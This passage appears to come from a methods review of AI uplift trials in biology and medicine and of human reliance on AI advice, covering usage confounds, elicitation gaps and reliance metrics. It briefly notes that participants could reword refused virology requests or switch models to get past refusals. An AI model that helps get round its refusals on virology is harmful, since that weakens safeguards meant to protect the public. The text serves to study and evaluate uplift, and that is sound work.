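|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 17 points | 0 points |
| 20 | 10 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| 40 | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

If help saturates and everyone sends between 20 and 40 messages, a comparison of heavy and light users would find no relationship between use and success, even though the model raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If the model helps only above a threshold and nobody sends more than 20 messages, the comparison would also find no relationship, but because the model has not helped anyone. The AI arm's usage data look the same in both cases. Only the control arm can distinguish them, because the AI arm would do better than the controls in the first case and no better in the second.

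An average of 23 messages a day makes saturation plausible for a task such as cell culture, where participants got step-by-step instructions from the models, because asking again for instructions that are already workable adds little. The half-hourly guesses in the written biology trial by Zhang and colleagues are more direct evidence, since they were collected partly to find when the models stopped helping. On most task sets, scores with AI kept improving over time while scores without it stayed roughly flat, so the help does not seem to have run out in the first half hour. The exception was a long virology task, on which scores with AI fell slightly.

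The cloning task in the laboratory trial looks more like a threshold. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them. The AI arm submitted its first requests sooner than the control arm, but Hong and colleagues found that the two arms made correct requests at similar rates. A nearly correct list might represent progress, but it would not count as a success. A participant could therefore get a lot of help from hundreds of messages and still be counted as a failure. Recording the furthest step each person reached, as the trial also did, would capture some of this help.

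More use can also be a drawback, because it takes time. In a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, five people used OpenAI's o1 model and five others used only the internet for a three-day laboratory task. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the model's replies were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. Using a model also leaves less time for other sources. Participants in the AI arm of the eight-week trial made fewer internet searches than those in the control arm, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people trained to use AI tools may forget that they can also use the internet. If a participant reads another long reply instead of watching a good video, the extra use could reduce their chance of success.

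A single odds ratio cannot capture these patterns because it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for each step up in use. If moderate users did best, the rise in success from light to moderate use and the fall from moderate to heavy use could cancel out, leaving an odds ratio close to 1. Dividing participants into several levels of use could reveal such a curve, but with 77 people, each level would contain very few.

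### When results change how much people use the model

Success can change how much someone uses the model, which is the reverse of the causation researchers usually assume. In the laboratory trial, participants could not start the virus-production task until they had succeeded in growing cells. Those who succeeded therefore had a new and harder task to ask about, which would tend to raise their token counts even if the models had not helped them grow cells.

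Much of the use in the trial also came too late to affect that task. In the AI arm, the median time to success in cell culture was 31 days out of about 53. So for roughly half of the arm, at least three weeks of messages came after the success that the usage test was meant to explain, and an average over every session includes those messages.

Participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues could stop once they felt stuck, so their progress affected how long they worked. Someone who worked for four hours might do better than someone who gave up after one, but this would not show that the extra three hours caused the better score. The person who gave up might have worked three more hours without getting any further.

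In the Los Alamos study, failure led to more use of the model. Three of the five people with the model completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Only the two who failed with the model used it for a second attempt, and one of them then succeeded. An expert also offered help to anyone who was stuck, which could include help writing another message to the model. A count of messages from this study would therefore partly measure how often people had difficulty.

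### Counting messages by task and date

Dates and task labels can remove some of these distortions. To study cell culture, a researcher could count only messages about cell culture and ignore everything sent after the participant succeeded. This would exclude questions about virus production and the weeks of use that came too late to affect the result. Hong and colleagues have the chat transcripts and the dates of success, so they should be able to do this count.

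Stopping the count at success creates a new problem, because people who never succeed keep adding to their totals. Suppose everyone sends five messages per session about cell culture until they succeed. Someone who succeeds in session 15 has sent 75 messages, while someone who never succeeds has sent 195 by session 39. Heavy users would appear more likely to fail, even though both people used the model at the same rate. Comparing messages per session would avoid this particular error. Another solution is to count everyone's messages over the same early period, such as the first week of work on the task, and leave out anyone who succeeded during it.

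The order of events can also show whether difficulty came before use. If a participant's messages cluster after failed attempts, need is probably driving much of the use. If bursts of questions tend to come before better attempts, that would suggest that the model helped, particularly if the participant changed something the model had told them to change. It would not be proof, because people often improve after a failure whether or not they ask for help. Researchers could check for the same pattern in the control arm, using searches instead of messages. If controls improve just as much after a burst of searching, the model may have added little.

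Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a laboratory task into independent segments, so that a participant who fails one can still attempt the next. This would make these counts easier to interpret, because every participant would have a result for every segment, which the researcher could match with the messages sent during that segment. Participants could ask about a segment without having succeeded at the previous one, though those who found a segment difficult would probably still send more messages about it.

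### Assigning the dose

Of the three biology trials, only the eight-week one tests whether the amount of use predicts success. The Los Alamos study reports who passed and failed in each group. Zhang and colleagues report the share of messages sent to each model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro receiving the most (33.5%), but not how scores varied with the number of messages. They also report that using Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through, had no significant impact on results, but only 11% of participants used it. The trial had 57 people, so that is at most about six, too few to show whether it made a difference.

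Established standards for reporting trials do little to encourage such analyses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that these standards give no guidance on documenting what users asked a model to do or whether they accepted or changed its output.

Researchers can avoid confounding by need by assigning the dose at random, so that people in difficulty are no more likely than others to receive a large one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes such a trial with 2,028 UK adults, though it studied companionship, not uplift. The researchers altered a model's internal workings to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behaviour, and randomly assigned each participant to one level. Participants then talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four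 weeks. The dose was the strength of this behaviour, not the amount of use, which the schedule kept similar for everyone.

Before the main trial, the researchers checked with 297 people that each increase in the setting produced a proportional change in the model's behaviour. Nobody has done an equivalent check for tokens in the laboratory trial, where 10,000 tokens might be a complete set of correct instructions for one participant and a series of wrong answers for another.

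## What participants ask, and what the model could have told them

To judge how much help a participant missed, researchers need to know what help the model could have given, not just how many messages the participant sent. One way to find out is to give the model the same questions directly. The model's score is then a baseline for judging elicitation, which means getting from a model the help it can give. If the model alone answers 60% of questions correctly and participants who use it answer 40%, they seem to have missed 20 percentage points, since they could have scored about 60% by pasting in each question and copying the reply.

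Participants' scores can be compared with the model's own score only on tasks the model can do alone, such as written and coding problems. The eight-week laboratory trial has no model-only score because a chatbot cannot grow cells.

### 57 novices and eight sets of problems

The trial by Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices in two cohorts. Ten, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on longer coding and design problems, typically one each, either with or without AI. Everyone had ordinary internet access.

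The problems came from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six were written tests, with a total of 206 questions and time limits of 1.5 to 6 hours per question. The other two were a set of coding tasks (up to 5 hours each) and a virology design problem (up to 13 hours). The results on the six written benchmarks depend heavily on the habits of ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good or bad at using a chatbot.

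Three of the written benchmarks ask participants to pick every correct statement from a list, and an answer counts only if the whole selection is correct. Someone guessing on a list of six statements would succeed about once in 64 tries, so low scores are normal.

Averaged across the benchmarks and adjusted for differences between people and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. The paper's abstract calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to accuracies of 12% to 27% from the same starting point. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies is more misleading when the starting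 accuracy is higher. For example, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise an accuracy of 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as many right answers.

Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without it. The exception was the long virology problem, where those with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model had little to add there because they had given all participants the key scientific paper.

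Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that experts took. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so this comparison favors the novices.

### The model alone against novices with the model

On most benchmarks, the best standalone model scored higher than the novices who had AI. The table shows four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues give both scores.

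| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Standalone model |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |

On the molecular biology test, novices using a model scored about half as high as a model working alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants generally used poor strategies, and add that participants may have trusted the models too little.

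On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, participants scored higher than the best model, 27.8% against 21.1%. The paper suggests that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but this result is weak evidence for that. The trial used only 18 questions from the exam, with one participant per question, so 27.8% corresponds to five right answers. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 51%, which includes the best model's score. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this benchmark early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online, and those participants may have found the answers too.

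### Why the gap is an imperfect measure of skill

The gap between the two scores would measure participants' skill only if the model were given the same test in both cases, and in this trial it often was not.

For the written benchmarks, the researchers gave each model the complete question in a fixed format that asked for all the correct statements, but participants wrote their own messages. One participant noticed that the models gave different answers depending on whether the message included the answer choices, and that a model tended to pick the best options instead of every correct one. A participant who forgets to say that several answers may be right will lose marks, even if the rest of the conversation is sensible.

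Refusals can distort the comparison in the other direction. On the long virology problem, two of the four standalone models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. If two models scored 70% and two always refused, the average would be 35%. A participant who meets a refusal can reword the request or switch to another model, so beating that average doesn't take much skill. On the same problem, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. They then graded participants on seven criteria for that part and the models on ten.

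The comparison also depends on which standalone model is used. Participants could not have known in advance which model would score highest. Comparing them with the average model instead of the best one avoids this problem, but the average includes weaker models that they may have had good reason to ignore.

A model's score on its own depends on how researchers ask the questions, even when the model and the questions stay the same. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this with 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times.

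When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many public leaderboards require, their standalone scores differed from the scores of people using the same model by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could write a normal reply, the average difference fell to 10 points. About half of the apparent gap therefore came from the single-letter format, which no ordinary user would choose.

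GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but people using GPT-4o outscored people using Llama by only 5 to 9 points. The models' standalone scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with a model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, but it would have been around 0.9 if people using the model had performed just as the model did alone.

### Three steps to a right answer

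A gap does not show what went wrong. For a participant to succeed through the model's help, three things have to happen. The participant has to supply the information that the model needs, the model has to state the right answer, and the participant has to adopt it. The chance of success by this route is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(information) × P(right answer, given the information) × P(adoption, given the right answer)

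Suppose that 60% of participants give the model the information it needs, that the model then gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that 70% of participants who see the right answer adopt it. The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 37.8%. The model tested alone always has the full information, so it scores 90%. The table shows how the chance of success would change if each step worked perfectly while the other two stayed the same.

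| Change | Information | Right answer | Adoption | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 70% | 37.8% |
| Everyone supplies the information | 100% | 90% | 70% | 63.0% |
| The model makes no mistakes | 60% | 100% | 70% | 42.0% |
| Everyone adopts right answers | 60% | 90% | 100% | 54.0% |

A flawless model would add only about four points, whereas better questions would add 25. No one could work this out from the final score alone, because 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 also gives 37.8%, and in that case the model would limit the score most.

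A researcher can use transcripts to separate the two cases by listing the facts the model needs, checking whether the participant mentioned them, looking for the right answer in the model's replies, and comparing those replies with the participant's final answer. Of 1,000 conversations in the example, 400 would fail because the model lacked information it needed, 60 because the model was wrong despite having the information, and 162 because the participant did not adopt a right answer. The other 378 would succeed.

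The breakdown leaves out successes where the participant already knew the answer or the model guessed it from an incomplete description, so overall accuracy can be higher than the product. The table is also based on the assumption that people who currently leave out information would adopt right answers as often as everyone else. They might adopt them less often if inattention causes people both to leave out information and to overlook right answers.

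Chang and colleagues used transcripts to do something close to this. They picked questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 standalone attempts, then looked at more than 300 conversations in which people using it got those questions wrong. In 36% of these conversations, the model stated the right answer but the person chose another one. In 43% it never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one.

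So in nearly two-thirds of these failures, GPT-4o had not given the participant a right answer to adopt. GPT-4o was reliably right when it had the full question, so the participants' messages are the most likely cause. In 69% of the conversations, the first real message did not closely restate the question. People often asked something related but different, or left out a number needed to solve a mathematics problem. These percentages are approximate because another instance of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

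### Medical self-assessment with a chatbot

The best-known case of a large gap is an Oxford trial that Bean and colleagues describe in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Members of the public read a medical scenario and had to say what condition the person might have and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control arm, any source they liked.

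*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a study with 1,298 participants. On their own, the models named the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios. Participants using one of those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control arm. Someone who had seen only the standalone score would have expected a large uplift.

If the models would have been right 94.9% of the time given the full scenario, the chance that a participant supplied enough information, multiplied by the chance that they then adopted the right answer, is at most 0.345/0.949, or about 36%. At that limit, it could be that only 36% of participants gave the model enough information and all of them accepted the right answer, or that everyone gave enough information and only 36% accepted it. If the two steps went equally badly, each succeeded about 60% of the time.

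The transcripts showed problems at all three steps. Participants often gave only part of the scenario. Small changes in wording could greatly change the models' replies, and two people who described nearly the same symptoms received opposite advice. In many conversations, the model named a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer.

How people describe symptoms can change a model's recommendation even when they leave nothing out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which some scenarios included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were toward less urgent care.

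Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from the participants. That explanation gives too little weight to the participants who saw a relevant condition and did not report it. But their experiment, run by Google through the Fitbit app, is good evidence that the information users give a chatbot matters. They randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four kept asking questions, either from a standard medical list or of the model's choosing, before reaching a diagnosis.

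The researchers compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them. All four versions of the chatbot that asked questions were more accurate than the user-led one, by 27.57% on average. Whether the questions came from the standard list made no significant difference. However, only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the comparison relies on their own reports.

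This experiment covers only the first two steps, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what the person concluded from it. The people in all five groups were alike on average, but they gave the model more information when it asked. A low score at the information step may therefore reflect a model that answers too soon as much as a participant who explains too little.

### How technically experienced students asked

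If supplying the right information is a skill, some people should be better at it than others. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) looked for such differences in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, a study of 36 students in a graduate data science course. Their fields ranged from computer science to journalism and music. The students did their homework in Google Colab, an online programming notebook with a built-in Gemini assistant, and a browser script recorded their messages, code and errors.

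Students with more technical experience got higher grades on the four homework assignments, even though everyone had the assistant (p = 0.041). Neither self-rated experience with language models nor self-rated communication skills predicted grades. A student who chats with a model every day may still not know what to tell it about a table of data.

Ma and colleagues analysed 7,315 log events from 28 of the students, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to divide the events into steps and label each one. Experienced students and novices both used AI in about 36% of steps, so a count of use would have shown no difference between them. They differed in when they asked for each kind of help. When novices asked for help with planning or improving their work, they were already in difficulty 64% of the time, compared with 43% for experienced students. The pattern was reversed for requests for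 explanations, which experienced students made when in difficulty 75% of the time, compared with 57% for novices.

Experienced students also succeeded more often when they used AI to write code, in 90% of steps against 79%. The experienced students with high grades wrote the best prompts, with about twice as many of the features the researchers looked for: clear instructions, relevant context and a task broken into parts.

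In one recurring error, Gemini could not see the names of the columns in a student's data, so it made up plausible ones and the code failed. An experienced student looked up the real name, told the model to use it, and got working code. A novice pasted in the error message and told the model not to use columns that didn't exist. This instruction was clear, but it didn't include the real name. The novice reworded it several times, got the same kind of failure, and then moved on to a different question.

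These comparisons are suggestive at best. They rest on 36 homework submissions, and one researcher checked a tenth of the labels and found 75% of them correct. The researchers also excluded students who used other AI tools or had short logs, so the rest may not be typical of the class. Experienced students also know more about programming, which would help them spot and fix bad code however they asked for it.

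The instructor gave a 90-minute live demonstration of how to use the assistant between an initial set of exercises and the first assignment. Ma and colleagues compared the logs from before and after, counting how often students took or missed an opportunity to use AI well. For the features of a good prompt, the share of opportunities taken rose by about 30% on average, though students still missed around a fifth. They improved less at evaluating their work. Even after the demonstration, they took fewer than half of their opportunities to ask the model for a critique of their results or an explanation of code or errors.

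The demonstration may not have caused the changes. Students had about 15 minutes per task in the initial exercises but two weeks for the later assignments, and they had attended ordinary lectures in between. There was also no comparison group that went without the demonstration. Some of the changes are based on almost no data. The share of opportunities in which students had the AI improve a prompt rose from 0% to 100%, but this behaviour was so rare that one or two cases could account for the whole change.

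The demonstration had included an example of Gemini failing because it could not see the data. In the end-of-course survey, one student still wrote, "I thought it already has taken the input that is there on the screen."

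## Accepting, checking and rejecting the model's answers

Participants do not always adopt a model's correct answers, and they sometimes copy its wrong ones. Researchers use "reliance" to mean adopting a model's answer. Over-reliance is adopting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones.

The simplest measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, the share of the model's answers that a participant adopts. Software can often record it without anyone judging the answers, as programming assistants do when they log each suggestion that a programmer keeps. The rate is therefore easy to collect, but it doesn't distinguish accepting good advice from accepting bad advice.

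### Why the acceptance rate explains little

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and two participants, Ana and Ben, each accept 70 of its answers. Ana accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 70% of each. Both get the question right 20% of the time when they reject the model's answer.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
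| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Answers rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected questions they get right | 6 | 6 |
| Score | 60% | 48% |

Ana scores 12 points more than Ben, although their acceptance rates are identical. The example slightly favors Ben. If each question has only one right answer, anyone who rejects that answer gets the question wrong, so the six questions Ben got right after rejecting the model's answer must all come from the 12 wrong answers he rejected. He corrected half of those, while Ana corrected only six of 24. If Ben also corrected a quarter, he would score 45%.

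More generally, let *q* be the share of questions the model gets right, *r* the share of right answers a participant accepts, *w* the share of wrong answers they accept, and *s* the chance that they find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Then

score = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w) × s

For Ana, this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 60%, the same score she would have got by accepting everything. She is good at spotting errors, but per 100 questions, the six right answers she rejects cancel out the six wrong ones she corrects. If the model's accuracy rose to 90% and her habits stayed the same, she would score 82.5%, well below the 90% she could get by accepting everything. Her acceptance rate would rise from 70% to 85% only because the model had improved.

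This is one way people using a model can score lower than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and they expect under-reliance to hurt performance more as models improve. The formula supports this prediction. The association is weaker evidence, because people may also defer more on questions where the model's answer is clear and right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* makes the broader complaint that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality.

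### Starting from the participant's own answer

Separating right from wrong advice is a big improvement, but it does not show whether the advice changed anyone's answers. Suppose Ana answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the model's answer to each, and can then change her own.

| Ana's first answer | Model's answer | Questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 |
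| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | 0 |

Ana ends up agreeing with 55 of the model's 60 right answers, but she had already given 35 of them herself. She also agrees with 31 of its 40 wrong answers, but she had made the same mistake on her own in 25 of those cases, so the model misled her only six times.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only the questions on which the participant and the model first disagree. They propose two measures:

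relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Ana's relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 80%, and her relative self-reliance is 9/15, or 60%. Her final score of 64% is higher than both her initial score (50%) and the model's score (60%). Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely appropriately on AI when the person and the AI do better together than either does alone.

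Each measure is hard to interpret without the other. Someone who never changes an answer has a relative self-reliance of 100% and a relative AI reliance of zero, and someone who always follows the model has the reverse. To see whether people can tell right advice from wrong, one has to compare how often they switch after each. Ana switches 80% of the time after right advice and 40% of the time after wrong advice.

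Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed set of measures. Ana's over-reliance is 78% (31/40) if it is the share of all wrong advice she ends up agreeing with, but 40% (6/15) if it is the share of her right first answers that wrong advice overturned. The formula in the review's appendix divides those six cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%.

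### Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw an AI prediction after each one, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen half of the workers also saw which words had influenced the prediction. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on only eight of the 16.

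| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (switched after right advice) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance (stayed after wrong advice) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People without explanations switched their answers after 28.1% of wrong advice and 29.6% of right advice. They were reluctant to switch whatever the advice, and showed almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong. This counts against Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 71.9% as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice. People with explanations switched after 30.5% of wrong advice and 38.9% of right advice, which suggests some ability to tell them apart.

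The researchers also argue that explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. It fell by 2.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so the data are also consistent with a fall as large as the 9.3-point rise in relative AI reliance. The accuracy result is better evidence for their claim. The advice lowered accuracy by 1.6 points without explanations and raised it by 2.5 points with them, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time.

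*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a less encouraging pattern. Explanations that included examples made people readier to accept good advice, increasing relative AI reliance compared with explanations that showed only which features mattered. They also made people readier to accept bad advice, reducing relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. Both changes raise the acceptance rate, so that rate alone could not have distinguished them.

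*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The explanations did not clearly help people spot errors. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Appropriate reliance can rise because people accept more advice overall. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice, their score rises by 3.5 points from the right advice and falls by 1.5 from the wrong, a net gain of two points.

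### Why uplift trials rarely record a first answer

Schemmer's measures require an answer that the participant gave before seeing the advice, and uplift trials seldom collect one. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants with AI could use it from the start, so even the first of their half-hourly guesses may have come from a model. In a laboratory, there may be no single answer to record.

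Researchers could ask participants for a first answer before showing them the model's advice, but this might change the behavior being measured. People who have already given an answer may think harder about the advice or defend their answer more stubbornly. According to Raees and Papangelis, methods that make people think before accepting advice are among the few that tend to improve reliance. A first answer is also a poor estimate of how well a participant would do without the model, because a control participant might spend hours searching the web before answering.

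Most evidence on reliance comes from situations unlike a long uplift trial. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were laypeople or online workers. About seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. Typical tasks included judging a loan application or identifying a bird, and the AI gave one recommendation per decision. In a long uplift trial, a novice who spends weeks with a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, compare models and learn from failed attempts.

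### Finding the model's mistakes

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which of the model's answers were wrong. On a written test, they can compare each reply with the answer key. Practical advice is harder to score, since one reply may contain ten instructions, nine of them right. Experts can grade such replies, but they may disagree. The experts should not know how the participant did, because they may look harder for mistakes if they know the experiment failed.

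Even perfect grading would not show how much harm the model's mistakes did. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, and so do people working alone. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and participants who ignore it get 80% and 20% right. These participants will be right on 65% of the questions the model answered correctly and 27.5% of those it answered wrongly. The model's mistakes appear to lower their accuracy by 37.5 percentage points, even though they ignored its answers.

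The same problem affects comparisons between participants. Someone who describes the task badly will receive more wrong answers and may also be worse at doing it. People whose logs contain more errors would do worse, but the errors may not be the reason.

Researchers can measure the effect of model errors by randomizing exposure to them, just as an ordinary uplift trial randomizes access to the model. For each question, a random draw decides whether the participant sees a correct answer or one that the researchers have altered to be wrong. Question difficulty and participant skill are then the same on average in both cases, so any difference in results comes from the error.

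This comparison measures how much success falls when people see wrong advice instead of right advice, not uplift. Suppose people succeed 60% of the time without a model, 80% with right advice and 40% with a planted error. An error then lowers success by 40 percentage points. A model wrong 10% of the time would still raise average success to 76%, while one wrong half the time would leave it at 60%. This assumes that people react the same way however often the model is wrong, though they would probably become more suspicious as mistakes became more common.

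In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues published a trial called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good reasons to doubt it. Doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI diagnosed written cases using recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw versions with deliberate errors in some cases. The doctors who saw the errors made less accurate diagnoses, which shows that errors can mislead even trained doctors. Because both groups had the model's advice, the trial can't show whether doctors do better or worse with ChatGPT than without it.

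Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. A researcher might insert a diagnosis that no current model would suggest, or write a more convincing mistake than the model would. In laboratory work, researchers would have to make sure that a false instruction could not hurt anyone.

### When participants adopt part of an answer

Many decisions are not a simple choice between accepting and rejecting. If the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the participant moves toward the advice. The usual measure is called weight of advice:

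weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone estimates that a task will take 100 minutes, the model says 200, and the person settles on 150. The weight of advice is 50/100, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. (Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction, which would mean dividing by zero whenever someone ignores the advice.) Like the acceptance rate, this measure does not depend on whether the advice is good. If the task actually takes 110 minutes, moving halfway toward the model's estimate increases the person's error from 10 minutes to 40.

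For written work, researchers can compare the submitted text with the model's output to see how much the participant kept. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment in which management consultants worked on business tasks with or without GPT-4. On a creative task that suited the model, consultants who kept more of its text tended to get higher grades. On another task, which the researchers designed to be one the model would likely get wrong, consultants with GPT-4 reached the right answer less often than those without it.

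The amount of text retained therefore has the same weakness as the other measures, because keeping more helps only when the text is good. It also misses ideas that participants took from the model but expressed in their own words. The consultants also chose how much to keep, and those who kept more may have received better text to begin with. If so, their higher grades do not show that others should have copied more.

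Participants can also receive a list of suggestions and choose which ones to follow. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya access to this kind of advice from an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Access made no clear difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while those whose businesses had been struggling did worse.

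The researchers' analysis suggests that which advice the owners followed, and how they carried it out, mattered more than what they asked or what the adviser told them. Past business performance was fixed before the trial, so the comparison between strong and weak businesses is fair, though the explanation for the difference is less certain. Owners of struggling businesses may have had less money to act on the better suggestions, which a chat log would not show.

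### Requests for materials in the laboratory trial

The cloning task in the eight-week laboratory trial is a rare case where decisions can be compared between arms, because all participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included items they did not need. The AI arm started requesting materials earlier, but Hong and colleagues found that both arms made correct requests at a similar rate.

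Over-reliance on the models' wrong recommendations could explain this. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong reply. The AI arm was also ahead at every earlier step of the task but behind at cloning, the final step.

The early requests might also have been sensible, because participants had unlimited attempts and could submit a doubtful list to find out whether it worked. The AI arm did not reach a correct request noticeably later than the controls, which suggests that its early mistakes did little harm.

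The chat logs could help separate these explanations. For each wrong request, a researcher could check whether a model had recommended that item. If it had, the participant adopted the model's error. If the model had recommended the right item and the participant chose another, the problem was under-reliance. If the model had mentioned neither item, the mistake was the participant's own. The controls' wrong requests would show how often novices choose those items without a model.

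Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm came to think the models were helping them less, while controls increasingly thought a model would have helped. People in the AI arm may have learned from bad experiences, but a general loss of trust makes people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Their results would reliably improve only if they could tell the two apart.

### Confidence and checking in the written biology trial

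One way to choose which answers to check is to pick those that seem doubtful. This works only if people's confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. Confidence is well calibrated when, for example, people are right about 80% of the time on answers they give with 80% confidence.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants were overconfident with and without AI. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it about 35%. Someone with AI who checked only the answers they doubted would therefore have missed many mistakes.

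Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants with AI were better calibrated, because they scored higher at the same stated confidence, at least above 40%. Higher accuracy alone could produce this result, even if participants were no better at judging their own answers. If everyone always claimed to be 90% confident and a model raised accuracy from 5% to 17%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 85 points to 73, although nobody's confidence would distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

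The model may even have increased the number of confident mistakes. Participants with AI were more confident at every checkpoint, and many of their ratings were between 90 and 100. Suppose they gave 40% of their answers with full confidence, and people without AI gave 15% of theirs that way. At the accuracies above, participants with AI would make about 22 fully confident mistakes per 100 answers, and people without AI about ten. The 40% and 15% are invented, but the example shows how calibration can improve while confident mistakes become more common.

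Many participants tried to check the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% did so, 80.5% asked for direct answers, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing models. The first figure includes anyone whose written reflections mentioned checking at least once, so it does not show how often they checked or whether checking helped. It also cannot be a share of the trial's 57 participants, because no whole number of people out of 57 or fewer gives 83.1%. The researchers may have counted some people more than once, for example once for each set of problems.

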